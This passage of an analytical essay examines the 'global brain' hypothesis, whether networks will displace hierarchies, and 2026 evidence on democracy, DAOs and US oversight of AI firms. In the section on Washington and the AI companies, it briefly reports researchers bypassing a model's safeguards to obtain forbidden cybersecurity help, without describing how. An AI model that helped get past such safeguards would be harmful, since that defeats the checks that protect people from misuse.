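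She thinks P3 is already true, even without brain implants, because the feedback loop between social media users and their feeds is enough. A fixed camera on a beach, by contrast, sends pictures and receives nothing back. Her description of social media is fair, but P3 is about nodes in a global brain system, so it can't be true while P2 is false. Her evidence supports the weaker claim that many people are in two-way loops with AI services.

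P4 is close to true by definition, since Schneider includes human users among the nodes of a global brain. In ordinary speech, exchanging information with a system doesn't make someone part of it. A tenant who keeps adjusting the thermostat, for example, isn't part of the heating system. Schneider compares the formation of a larger system to cells losing some of their freedom when they join into a body. But most of a body's cells can't survive outside it, whereas a person can give up a phone, though doing so may be hard. As she notes, someone whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really opt out and still do the job.

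Being a d-node also doesn't mean that a person's mind extends into the network. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or phone can form part of its user's mind. Schneider thinks using a laptop isn't enough to extend the mind, though a well-integrated brain implant might be. Her argument doesn't depend on who is right.

### When a group is an agent

An autonomous global brain would have to be an agent of some kind, and connecting many people and machines does not automatically create one. A crowd leaving a stadium, for example, spreads out over the exits, but the crowd as a whole has no aim. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent has a view of how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts on both. A group can meet these conditions if its members organise themselves suitably, but keeping the group's views consistent is difficult even when every member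 is perfectly logical.

The standard illustration is a court of three judges deciding whether a man is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if the contract forbade him to do a certain thing and he did it.

| | Did he do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
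| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit discusses a case with the opposite pattern in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). An appellant deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges vote for a retrial.

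If the contract court votes only on liability, the man wins. If it votes on the two premises and accepts what follows, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. Pettit's title refers to groups that use the second method, deriving their conclusions from the reasons they have accepted. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that a group will answer every question consistently if the procedure must accept any consistent views the members may hold, weigh all members equally and treat every question alike.

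List and Pettit can accept that the court is only three people and a rule, because their theory doesn't require an extra judge. They argue that the members' opinions on a conclusion aren't enough to predict what such a group will conclude. A real court can tolerate some inconsistency because it can publish the judges' reasons alongside the result. But a group that has to act on its conclusions for years needs a way to notice when they conflict and to decide which one to give up.

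Humanity as a whole has little of this kind. Governments promise to cut emissions while subsidising fuel, and no one has the job of reconciling the two. This is a problem for Heylighen's assurance that the global brain's goals will be those of humanity. Suppose one voter wants flood defences funded only by borrowing, a second wants them funded only by taxes, and a third wants no defences, new taxes or new debt. Two of the three then favour the defences, but two oppose new taxes and two oppose new debt. A person or an algorithm must choose which majority's wish to ignore, and the phrase "humanity's goals" obscures the power involved in that choice.

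Schneider sets a lower standard for calling a system "agential", requiring only that it act independently and adapt. A swarm of AI programs that attacked computers and changed its tactics under pressure would qualify, even if its members held contradictory views. Her standard is more useful for questions of safety, because a system can do great damage without being consistent. But coordination alone doesn't meet it, so statistical tests that detect coordination in a group can't by themselves show that the group is an agent.

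### Social technology or planetary mind

A political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, all of which changed how people use what other people know. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, writes that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi develop the view further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

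On this reading, a network of people and language models resembles a society that has just acquired the printing press. The comparison makes it clear that a model's answers depend on what millions of people have written, which talk of artificial minds can obscure. It also draws attention to who owns the technology and who loses out because of it.

But a social technology can also be an agent. By List and Pettit's standard, a market is not an agent, but a well-run ministry may well be one, since it has aims, keeps records, and corrects decisions that contradict each other. Farrell and colleagues' view is also more persuasive for a model that only answers questions than for AI agents built on such models, which pursue tasks over many steps. They could reply that a bureaucracy pursues tasks too. In that case their disagreement with Schneider is partly about words, and both sides would still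 have to ask who can redirect the whole arrangement.

The American writer Robert Wright goes to the other extreme in *The God Test* (2026), which revives Teilhard's noosphere. According to Undark's book review, he asks readers to take seriously a future global brain whose neurons are human brains and, increasingly, AIs. Each AI has absorbed a condensed version of what humanity knows, so Wright calls each one a brain of brains, and the whole network a "brain of brains of brains". He also suggests that evolution may have a purpose even if it obeys ordinary natural laws. The network's structure does not show that evolution has a purpose, since a system can become more complex without having one.

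Wright's picture combines Heylighen's view of who belongs to the global brain with Schneider's emphasis on AI, and it raises a question for both about variety. Heylighen wrote in 2000 that the global brain owes its intelligence to the variety of its members, and that if everybody made the same choices it would be no smarter than one person. But millions of the new "neurons" may be copies of a few models from a few companies. If people in every country take advice from the same model, these new members add few new points of view to the network.

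### Agency without consciousness

None of this shows whether a global brain would feel anything. A company can be an agent in List and Pettit's sense, but few people think it can suffer. A newborn baby can suffer even though it can hardly plan. Schneider therefore doesn't claim that a global brain would be conscious, and recommends waiting for evidence about consciousness in AI generally.

Heylighen was less cautious in 2000, but he used special definitions. He defined feelings as a system's reactions to whatever helps or hinders its goals, and self-awareness as the ability to reflect on its own functioning. By the second definition, a ministry that audits itself well would be self-aware. His example of a collective feeling was the grief after the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Millions of people grieved, and the media spread and intensified their grief, but that doesn't require a separate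 being that also grieved. A global brain could therefore be dangerous without being conscious, and it could solve problems without deserving the moral concern that people owe one another.

### The market, the company and the internet

Three familiar systems show how far apart the definitions are.

| System | Heylighen's definition | Schneider's definition | Group agent, by List and Pettit's standard |
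|---|---|---|---|
| The world market | A part of the global brain | No | No |
| One company's linked services | A part of the global brain | Possibly, as a leashed global brain | The company is, but the services alone need not be |
| The internet | With its users, an early form of the global brain | Not as a whole | No |

The world market makes some of the decisions in Heylighen's global brain, since what people buy influences what factories make. But it is only one part of that brain, because prices don't store libraries of knowledge or produce discoveries. Schneider would count the market as a complex adaptive system, like any economy, but it is not an artificial intelligence, even though programs do much of the trading. It isn't a group agent either, because it has no procedure for detecting conflicts between its own effects. If it encourages people to build houses on a flood plain and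 also makes those houses impossible to insure, builders, insurers and governments have to deal with the conflict.

A company's linked services are the best candidate for Schneider's kind of global brain. Alphabet's services use the internet's content, recognise faces and speech, and include users and data centres all over the world, while its board and managers control them. If the services are integrated enough, they form a leashed global brain. They could not be the whole of Heylighen's global brain, because his has no organisation in charge and includes even people who never use these services. Alphabet would still be an agent if it sold its AI services and went into shipping, so its agency doesn't show that the services have agency.

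In 2007 Heylighen called the internet, together with its users, an embryonic global brain. The cables, computers and technical standards alone are no more a brain than the telephone network is. Schneider describes the internet as a collection of fairly unintegrated programs, and says she is not committed to the idea that all of it will become one hyperintelligent system. She worries more about the megasystems that particular services may form.

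A global brain therefore exists by Heylighen's definition, but only as a loose network with many decision-makers and no settled way to resolve their disagreements. Heylighen has at times used a stricter standard, writing in his history of the idea that Wikipedia was still far from an active, autonomous global brain. Whether one exists by Schneider's definition depends on how tightly the largest companies and the most secretive governments have linked their systems, which outsiders can't fully observe.

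In 2007 Heylighen guessed that most of the developments he predicted would take place within ten to twenty years, and he accepted that if several predictions failed, people should look for a better model. The results so far are mixed. Systems that learn associations from their users' behaviour are now widespread, though companies own them. He also expected cities to build automatic tunnels that would deliver shopping to every basement and remove rubbish, but no large city has done so, and one year of the twenty remains.

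## The argument that networks will replace hierarchies

Of all the predictions Heylighen made in 2007, the decline of hierarchies would change politics most, and he argued for it at length. He begins with firms and hospitals, borrows two laws from cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) and ends with society as a whole. Heylighen doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

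1. Organisations exist because dealing with outsiders takes effort, and a standing arrangement saves that effort.
2. Better communication and greater trust make outsiders easier to deal with.
3. No centre can match the variety of everything it governs, so it has to let the parts decide how to do their work.
4. The more capable the parts are, the fewer levels of command they need above them, and technology is making them more capable.
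5. Hierarchies therefore flatten, and many turn into heterarchies, with no organisation subordinate to another.

His example is a hospital, which exists to cure patients but also employs cooks, technicians and cleaners. The managers know little about cleaning and have no time to improve it, yet they need clean rooms every day and can't look for a new cleaner each morning. Once they can easily reach a specialist firm and count on a quick response, they can close the cleaning department. The firm serves many hospitals, so it can afford reserve staff and machines and can research better methods. Neither side is the other's boss. The managers specify which rooms to clean and to what standard, and the firm decides how.

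### Why anybody has a boss

Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of dealing with outsiders, such as finding and comparing suppliers, agreeing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. The idea goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), though Heylighen credits the economist Oliver Williamson. Coase asked why people work for bosses if markets coordinate them so well, and answered that using a market has costs too. A firm keeps taking on tasks until doing one more itself costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

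On this account, a firm's size depends on the cost of using the market and the cost of organising people, and technology can lower both. Suppose a hospital spends 80 on its cleaners' wages and materials and 20 on supervising them. An outside firm would charge 75, and the hospital would spend another 30 on contracts and checks. The hospital keeps its own cleaners because they cost 100 in total, while outsourcing would cost 105. If email halves the cost of contracts and checks, outsourcing becomes cheaper, at 90. But if email also lets one supervisor oversee the whole building, and supervision falls to 5, the hospital's own cleaners cost 85 and it keeps them. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms smaller only if it cut the cost of using the market by more than it cut the cost of organising people.

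In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano models two effects of technology separately. Workers in his model solve common problems themselves and pass the rest up to specialists, who pass the hardest ones higher still. For example, a technician who can't repair a scanner asks a senior engineer. Technicians learn more and ask less if learning becomes easier, but if asking becomes easier, they learn less and send a larger share of problems up. These changes have opposite effects on how much workers rely on specialists, but Heylighen treats both as a general loss of friction.

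Garicano, Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested the model on American and European manufacturers in 2014. Some technologies give people information where they work, such as planning software for plant managers and design software for production workers. In firms that used these, staff had more autonomy and each manager oversaw more people. In firms with internal networks, which make it easier to consult headquarters, both groups had less autonomy. Firms that already trust their staff might buy different software, so the economists also used outside influences on the choice of technology, such as a firm's distance from the place where the planning software originated, and the results became stronger. Easier communication, on which Heylighen's second premise relies, can therefore centralise decisions within firms, but the study didn't test whether firms hand more work to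 outsiders.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, adds AI to a model of this kind. If the AI agents know little, they take over routine work, some people move up to solving exceptional problems, and firms become smaller and less decentralised. If the agents know a great deal, they take over the exceptional problems, some people move down to routine work, and firms become larger and more decentralised. "More decentralised" here means that workers solve more problems without help, which can be true even if every adviser above them is a machine. These results are deductions from a model that allows firms at most two layers, so it can't show whether AI would add layers or remove them.

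The specialists in Garicano's model also answer questions rather than give orders. A junior doctor who phones a consultant may be free to ignore the advice. Models of this kind show that knowledge can concentrate at the top as communication improves. Whether authority also concentrates there depends on who has the power to fire people.

### What a centre can regulate

The third premise rests on the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in the 1950s. The law concerns regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep a result steady while circumstances change.

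Suppose a dam keeper wants the reservoir to rise by the same amount every day. The river brings between one and eight units of water, always in whole units, and the gate has four settings, which release 0, 2, 4 or 6 units. The keeper can do no better than this:

| River brings | Keeper releases | Reservoir rises by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 5 or 6 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
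| 7 or 8 | 6 | 1 or 2 |

With eight disturbances and four responses, the keeper is left with at least two outcomes (eight divided by four). At any one setting, different inflows produce different rises, so each setting can produce the desired rise for only one inflow. Four settings can do this for four inflows, but the other four will produce a different rise. With eight suitable settings, the keeper could hold the rise constant.

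The general formula is V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V is variety in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one possibility. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of responses and E the set of outcomes. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond. The keeper faces 3 bits of disturbance and has 2 bits of response, so without buffering at least 1 bit of variety remains, which means at least two possible outcomes. If a marsh upstream absorbed the difference between one unit and two, between three and four, and so on, K would be 1 and the keeper could hold the reservoir to a single rise.

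People often quote a stronger form of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn reject this version because it leaves out buffering. Their example is a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many kinds of poison. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology that may lead designers to overlook other ways of controlling things. Ashby might have accepted the word "tautology", since he held that his law was a theorem no experiment could overturn, which leaves the practical question of how often its conditions hold.

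Governments often escape those conditions by reducing the variety they face. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how states imposed permanent surnames and standard weights and measures, which made their subjects easier to count and tax. A tax office that makes everyone fill in the same form doesn't need a separate response for each taxpayer. Scott showed that such simplification can do great harm, but it lets a small centre govern a large population.

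Even where the law applies, it supports only delegation, which is a weaker conclusion than Heylighen's. Hospital managers who can't plan every detail of the cleaning must leave those details to someone else. That can be an outside firm, but it can also be a head cleaner whom they appoint, instruct and may dismiss. Armies have long delegated in this way, as when a general orders a battalion to take a hill and lets its officers choose the route.

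### Tasks too complex to command

The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam makes a more specific argument against command in *Complexity rising* (2002). Bar-Yam measures a system's complexity by the number of independent behaviours an observer can see. The count depends on the scale of the behaviour, which is larger when more parts act together. A complexity profile gives the count at every scale. People milling about in a square do thousands of different things, but from a distance the crowd stays in place, so its complexity is high at small scales and almost zero at large ones. A Roman legion on the march has little complexity at any scale, because everyone does the same thing, but its behaviour is visible from miles away.

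Organising the same people differently trades one kind of complexity for another. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) illustrates this with a factory. If all the workers join one assembly line, they can make many copies of a single product, whereas working separately they can make many different products but only a few of each. A fixed group of workers therefore can't maximise both the efficiency of the assembly line and the adaptability of working separately.

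Bar-Yam's claim about command applies to an idealised hierarchy, in which people coordinate only through their superiors. If one department's work affects another, their shared superior must account for the effect. The person at the top must therefore understand every way the largest divisions affect each other, so the divisions' joint behaviour can't be more complex than that person can handle. A hierarchy increases the scale of one person's decisions but not their complexity. Bar-Yam argues that networks can exceed this limit because their members influence each other directly, as neurons do.

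Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the limit to committees as well as individuals, and explain why choosing the right action is harder than having enough actions to choose from. An organisation with ten possible actions may have enough variety for ten situations, but there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. Their main example of failure is the command economy, in which no person or group could understand the allocation of all labour and resources. This agrees with Hayek's point about local knowledge.

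The claim is weak because few real hierarchies resemble the ideal. Companies with chief executives can build airliners, even though no single person understands every part of one, because engineers in different departments talk to one another. Bar-Yam accepts that all real organisations have such lateral links and that his limit doesn't apply to them in the same way. A government may therefore survive growing complexity by letting its ministries and cities deal with each other directly while keeping its authority over them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam themselves give an example in which cities copy one another's successful policies under a national government that keeps significant control.

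Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also deny that any type of hierarchy is better in general. Manufacturing and delivering vaccines is a large-scale task with few variations, so it suits direction from the top, whereas caring for individual patients varies from case to case and needs local discretion. Lateral links can fail too, because people who imitate each other too closely behave like a herd. On this theory, a society should use central command for some tasks and networks for others, shifting towards networks only if its tasks become more varied. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam admit that they haven't calculated exact profiles for their examples, though they think rough comparisons are enough to reveal large mismatches. Without measurements, however, people may decide that a task is too complex for central command only after central command has failed.

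### How many levels

The fourth premise, from the Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin, is that the weaker and more uncertain the available regulators are, the more hierarchy it takes to get the same result (quoted in Joslyn, 1993, *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*). Each level of control removes some of the variation that the level below has let through. But extra levels also delay and distort reports and orders on their way up and down, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains, so it is best to have few levels and make each as capable as possible.

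Suppose, for example, that 64 kinds of disturbance reach an agency, and each level of staff can cut the number to a quarter. Three levels are enough, because 64 falls to 16, then to 4, then to 1. If better-trained staff can cut the number to an eighth at each level, the agency needs only two levels. But if the number of kinds of disturbance then grows to 512, it needs three again.

The premise therefore leads to flatter hierarchies only if people's abilities grow faster than the variety of their problems. The results on planning and design software suggest that technology makes staff more capable, but in Heylighen's account it also multiplies the problems. He compares society to a row of billiard balls, each knocking into the next. With less friction, the movement travels further, so a poor harvest in one country can affect production in another, the stock market in a third and jobs in a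 fourth. He doesn't show that abilities will grow faster than problems. The Principia Cybernetica entry, which he wrote with Joslyn, adds that when variety becomes too great for one regulator, a higher level of control must appear. Their theory could predict flatter organisations with a new authority above them, and Heylighen does expect global institutions to grow in importance.

*The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) extends Ashby's theory to human society and examines the conditions under which social classes and hierarchies exist. According to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; The Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, Aulin held that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per head rises, so that democracy flourishes as the economy grows. Even if that is right, a society may have more hierarchy than it needs. Officials seldom abolish their own posts, even when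 the posts have become unnecessary, and Heylighen grants that the tall pyramids of traditional bureaucracies partly reflected a taste for pecking orders.

### From flat to leaderless

A flat hierarchy is still a hierarchy, so Heylighen needs a further step to reach heterarchy. Outsourcing only partly provides it. The cleaning firm now commands the cleaners instead of the hospital, and they may have less say there than before. The hospital and the firm deal with each other as separate businesses, but they are equal only while both have alternatives. Heylighen also expects mergers, and in some industries global monopolies, because cheap transport and communication let the strongest supplier reach everyone. A hospital that could buy cleaning from only one company in the world would have little influence over it.

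An older argument seems to rule out the final step. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems usually consist of parts within parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about a thousand pieces each. Tempus assembled each watch in one go, and it fell apart if a customer interrupted him. Hora made stable units of ten pieces, combined ten of these into a larger unit, and then combined ten larger units into a watch. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a piece is added, Hora completes about nine in ten of the units he starts, while Tempus completes about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts. Systems built from stable smaller units are therefore much more likely to arise and survive.

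Simon called such systems hierarchies, but he didn't mean only those in which a superior gives orders. Hora's units don't command their pieces, and a city's neighbourhoods have no authority over their households. Wikipedia's articles consist of sections, and its editors divide into groups that look after particular subjects. Simon's argument gives good reason to expect clusters within clusters in a large network, but not a chief in each cluster, so it doesn't refute Heylighen's conclusion.

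John Stewart, who explained the growth of cooperation by warlords' interest in protecting their subjects, does contradict this argument. In two articles from 2019 and 2020, quoted in Ronfeldt's *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Stewart predicts that cooperative organisations at every level will form nested hierarchies, with powerful management organising each level at first, again because somebody must have the power to restrain free riders. He adds that no such manager will arise on its own for the whole planet. At lower levels, competition between groups favoured the well-managed ones, but there can be only one global organisation at a time, so people will have to build it deliberately.

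Ronfeldt distinguishes four basic forms of society: tribes, hierarchies, markets and networks. He objects that Stewart focuses on hierarchies and neglects the other three, which also nest inside one another. He finds it strange to deny that global organisations compete when rival powers already do, and he thinks talk of a single global organisation is closer to fantasy than to theory. The existence of rival powers is a strong objection to Stewart's forecast of a unified world, but it doesn't answer Stewart's point about free riders.

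Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources answers more of Stewart's objection. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers around Valencia who have shared irrigation water for centuries. They elect officials who can fine those who take more than their share. Stewart is right that somebody must enforce the rules, but the enforcers can answer to the people they police. But Ostrom's farmers knew their canals and could watch their neighbours, and few of the world's eight billion people can watch one another that way.

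### From firms to states

Cadell Last turns the theory into a political programme. The P2P Foundation reproduces a passage from his 2016 paper, *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, in which he argues for large political collectives that would be "post-state" and "post-capital". They would coordinate through distributed mechanisms instead of a state, and give everybody open access to what they produce. A commons is a resource that its users share and look after together, as Ostrom's farmers do with their water.

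Last argues partly by elimination. If theorists of the global brain offer no account of how people could govern themselves on this scale, he expects others to fill the gap in one of two ways. One is to leave everything to the market, as he thinks the futurist Ray Kurzweil does, and wait for competition to produce machines that bring abundance. The other is a "Global State", in which a small elite develops advanced technology in secret and stops others from developing it openly. He sees this tendency in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2015 talk at the United Nations on the dangers of AI.

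Last argues for what people should build, whereas Heylighen forecasts what will happen. Last thinks national governments are too attached to their own power for a converging world, but he leaves open what form the new collectives would take. The choice he presents is also too narrow, because several states could regulate AI by treaty, in public, without merging into one or leaving the matter to the market.

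Heylighen's premises could support such a programme only if they applied to states as well as firms. The premises about variety are the easiest to apply to states. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that a United States government with too much power at the federal level couldn't suit the variation between localities, while one with too little couldn't handle problems that need a national response. But this argument is about which level of government should decide. Town councils that take over decisions from the capital are still governments, with the power to fine people.

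The premises about transaction costs carry over much less well. A hospital can do without its own cleaning department because it can sue a cleaning firm that takes the money and leaves the rooms dirty. Heylighen writes that without enforceable contracts or fair play, market transactions will generally not benefit both sides. Low transaction costs between strangers therefore depend partly on courts and police. Without them, firms would have reason to bring their suppliers back under their own control. Heylighen leaves society as a whole to ensure honest dealing, so his heterarchy of hospitals and cleaning firms assumes an authority over both.

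States also hold coercive power, which weakens the effect of competition on them. A hospital that overpays for cleaning may lose money until its managers change course, but residents who dislike the police can't hire a different force. Heylighen argues that even a monopoly or a government agency faces outside pressure to perform better. Voters, lenders and emigrants do apply such pressure, but a government with a loyal army can resist it for decades.

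Societies also face pressure from rival states, which often favours hierarchy. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam argue that when two armies are equally versatile, the one that can coordinate on a larger scale will probably win. A loose guerrilla force has the advantage in jungle or mountains, as the United States found in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, but in open country the side that can do more with large formations has the advantage. A society that replaced its state with a network might govern itself very well and still need an army that could defend open country.

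Governments can still outsource a good deal. A city can hire a company to collect its rubbish for the same reasons the hospital hired its cleaners, and the company may serve ten other cities without being subordinate to any of them. But residents must pay for the service through their taxes whether they want it or not.

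## Whether hierarchies have in fact given way

Hiring a company to collect the rubbish changes how a city gets the job done, but the council still decides what happens. The displacement claim requires cases in which people who hold no office increasingly get their way, which Heylighen predicted nearly twenty years ago. The evidence comes from the networks themselves, the states he expected to lose influence, and the companies that own the machines the networks run on.

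### Leaders inside the networks

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic reason to doubt that any large association can stay free of rulers. In *Political Parties* (1911) he examined socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. These parties preached equality, so if a few people ruled even there, the same would probably happen elsewhere. Michels reasoned that thousands of members can't meet for every decision, so they appoint officials. The officials learn to manage the funds and edit the newspaper, and after some years hardly anyone else could do their jobs. Most members are glad to leave the work to them. In time the officials care more about preserving the party, and their posts, than about the revolution the members joined for. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, or rule by a few.

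Wikis ought to be an exception to the law, since volunteers write them and anyone can open an account. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested this on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by the company Wikia, using every edit from the company's founding in 2004 until April 2010. They focused on administrators. If Michels was right, a small group should keep these posts as a wiki grows and start to use them against other members.

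Administrator posts did become harder to get as wikis grew. The odds that a wiki would add an administrator fell by about a fifth with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of contributors (nearly a tripling, if the logarithm is natural). Administrators also did more of the governing on larger wikis. Among wikis with the same total of administrative edits, those with 1 per cent more accounts had 3 per cent more such edits by administrators. Among wikis whose experienced contributors were equally active, those with 1 per cent more accounts had 5 per cent more cases of administrators undoing those contributors' work.

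The last result is the weakest support for Michels, because an administrator who undoes a veteran's edit may be protecting her own position or removing a mistake, and a count of undone edits doesn't show which. The other two results don't depend on anybody's motives. All three are averages, however, and Shaw and Hill noticed that some wikis were more robustly democratic than others, but left the explanation to future research. Oligarchs on a wiki also have less power than Michels's party bosses, let alone a government, because unhappy contributors can copy the text and leave.

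Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) were an attempt to do without any officers. As Pahari explains in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), people who hold a DAO's digital tokens jointly manage programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no single keeper. Another program sets how they vote and how much each vote counts. People still vote on the decisions in today's DAOs, whereas Veitas and Weinbaum imagined software agents handling the business.

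Usually only a few of those votes matter. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), one delegate controlled half of the delegated votes in ENS, a registry of readable names for blockchain addresses. Thirteen delegates were enough for a majority at Compound, a lending service, and sixteen at Uniswap, a token exchange. In the ballots that *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) covers, the largest voter cast 46 per cent of the votes on average and the largest two cast 65 per cent, although concentration declined gradually over the period. Uniswap's top voter was a16z, a venture capital firm, according to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*. The number of holders who had delegated their votes to it rose from 100 to 125 between two counts.

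Pahari traces part of this concentration to rules that designers introduced to improve security or participation, such as delegation. Someone with ten tokens has little reason to study every proposal, so she lends her votes to somebody she has heard of, and well-known delegates become more powerful. Michels's party members handed over power for much the same reason. Pahari also blames registration and staking, in which holders lock up their tokens. These steps probably favour large holders, who have more to gain from completing them.

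DAOs are a poor test of knowledge ecologies, though, because members gain votes by owning tokens, as shareholders do by owning shares, and not by making good proposals. Power can concentrate without managers, as it has in DAOs, and even where people gain influence by contributing, as it has in the wikis.

### States

In 2007 Heylighen saw "an on-going increase in freedom, individualism, democracy and decentralization" and forecast that it would continue. He expected closer integration to limit dictators and robber barons more than ordinary people, because interdependent organisations cannot easily dominate one another.

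*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite trend. Its figures come from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Countries where freedom of expression was getting worse | 7 | 44 |
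| Share of the world's people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

The size of the decline depends partly on how it is measured. The average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995 if every country counts equally, and to where it was in 1978 if every person does, largely because India then weighs so heavily. Some classifications are also uncertain, and Nord and colleagues, who count 87 democracies, allow that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Even the mildest of these readings contradicts the expectation that democracy would keep spreading.

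The details of democracy's decline suggest that power has been moving upwards. The decline alone wouldn't show this, because an elected government is a hierarchy too, and a dictator could abolish elections while losing control over daily life. In the United States, V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while elections held steady. Worldwide, government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries within ten years, and academic and cultural expression became less free in 41. These governments are restricting the exchanges on which a knowledge ecology depends.

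Governments have also learned to control the internet. China filters foreign websites and has blocked every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019. In November 2019, during protests, Iran cut most of its population off from the global internet for about a week. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 because the site would not remove passages about Turkey's role in the Syrian war. Access returned in January 2020, after another part of the state, the Constitutional Court, had ruled against the ministry's ban.

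### Washington and the AI companies

In 2026 the American government moved to oversee AI, a network technology that private companies had until then released as they saw fit. On 2 June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would share their most advanced models with the government before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

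Ten days later, the AI company Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using two models, the generally available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everybody. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

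The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

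In a knowledge ecology, the specialists' open letter would have counted for more than the official position of the directive's sender, because the specialists had given their reasons in public and the government had named no specific concern in its letter. The models still stayed off for nineteen days. According to the Atlantic Council, the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls after Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. The open letter may have shortened the ban, but no public record shows that it did.

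OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. A CNBC report, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

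The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name, although it grants that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. The government finished its framework in August but hadn't published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. By December the government was also setting deadlines for changes inside the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists six firms, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

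This is strong evidence that governments can still command the companies behind global networks, but it concerns one unusually powerful government. A ministry in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 lost access on the same evening as everyone else and had no say in when it came back. Many states may be losing influence over the systems they use, but in this case they lost it to the United States rather than to a network.

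### The companies that run the networks

Wikipedia's volunteers need no chief executive, but most of their readers reach the site through search engines, browsers and phones that a few large companies control. A few companies also dominate cloud computing, the rental of storage and processing in somebody else's data centres. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud computing. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. The same two companies also lead in most of the world outside China.

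The Center for American Progress says three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also have a clear lead in advanced AI models. This lead is a measure of quality, not market share, and Meta, Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek also build advanced models. But someone who wants the best available model has few suppliers to choose from, and in June 2026 a single order removed two models from the available choices overnight.

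Heylighen can claim the mergers as a success, but he misjudged their effect on power. Dependence protects against domination only when it is roughly equal on both sides. A hospital that keeps its records in Microsoft's data centres would need months to move them, but losing one hospital would barely affect Microsoft.

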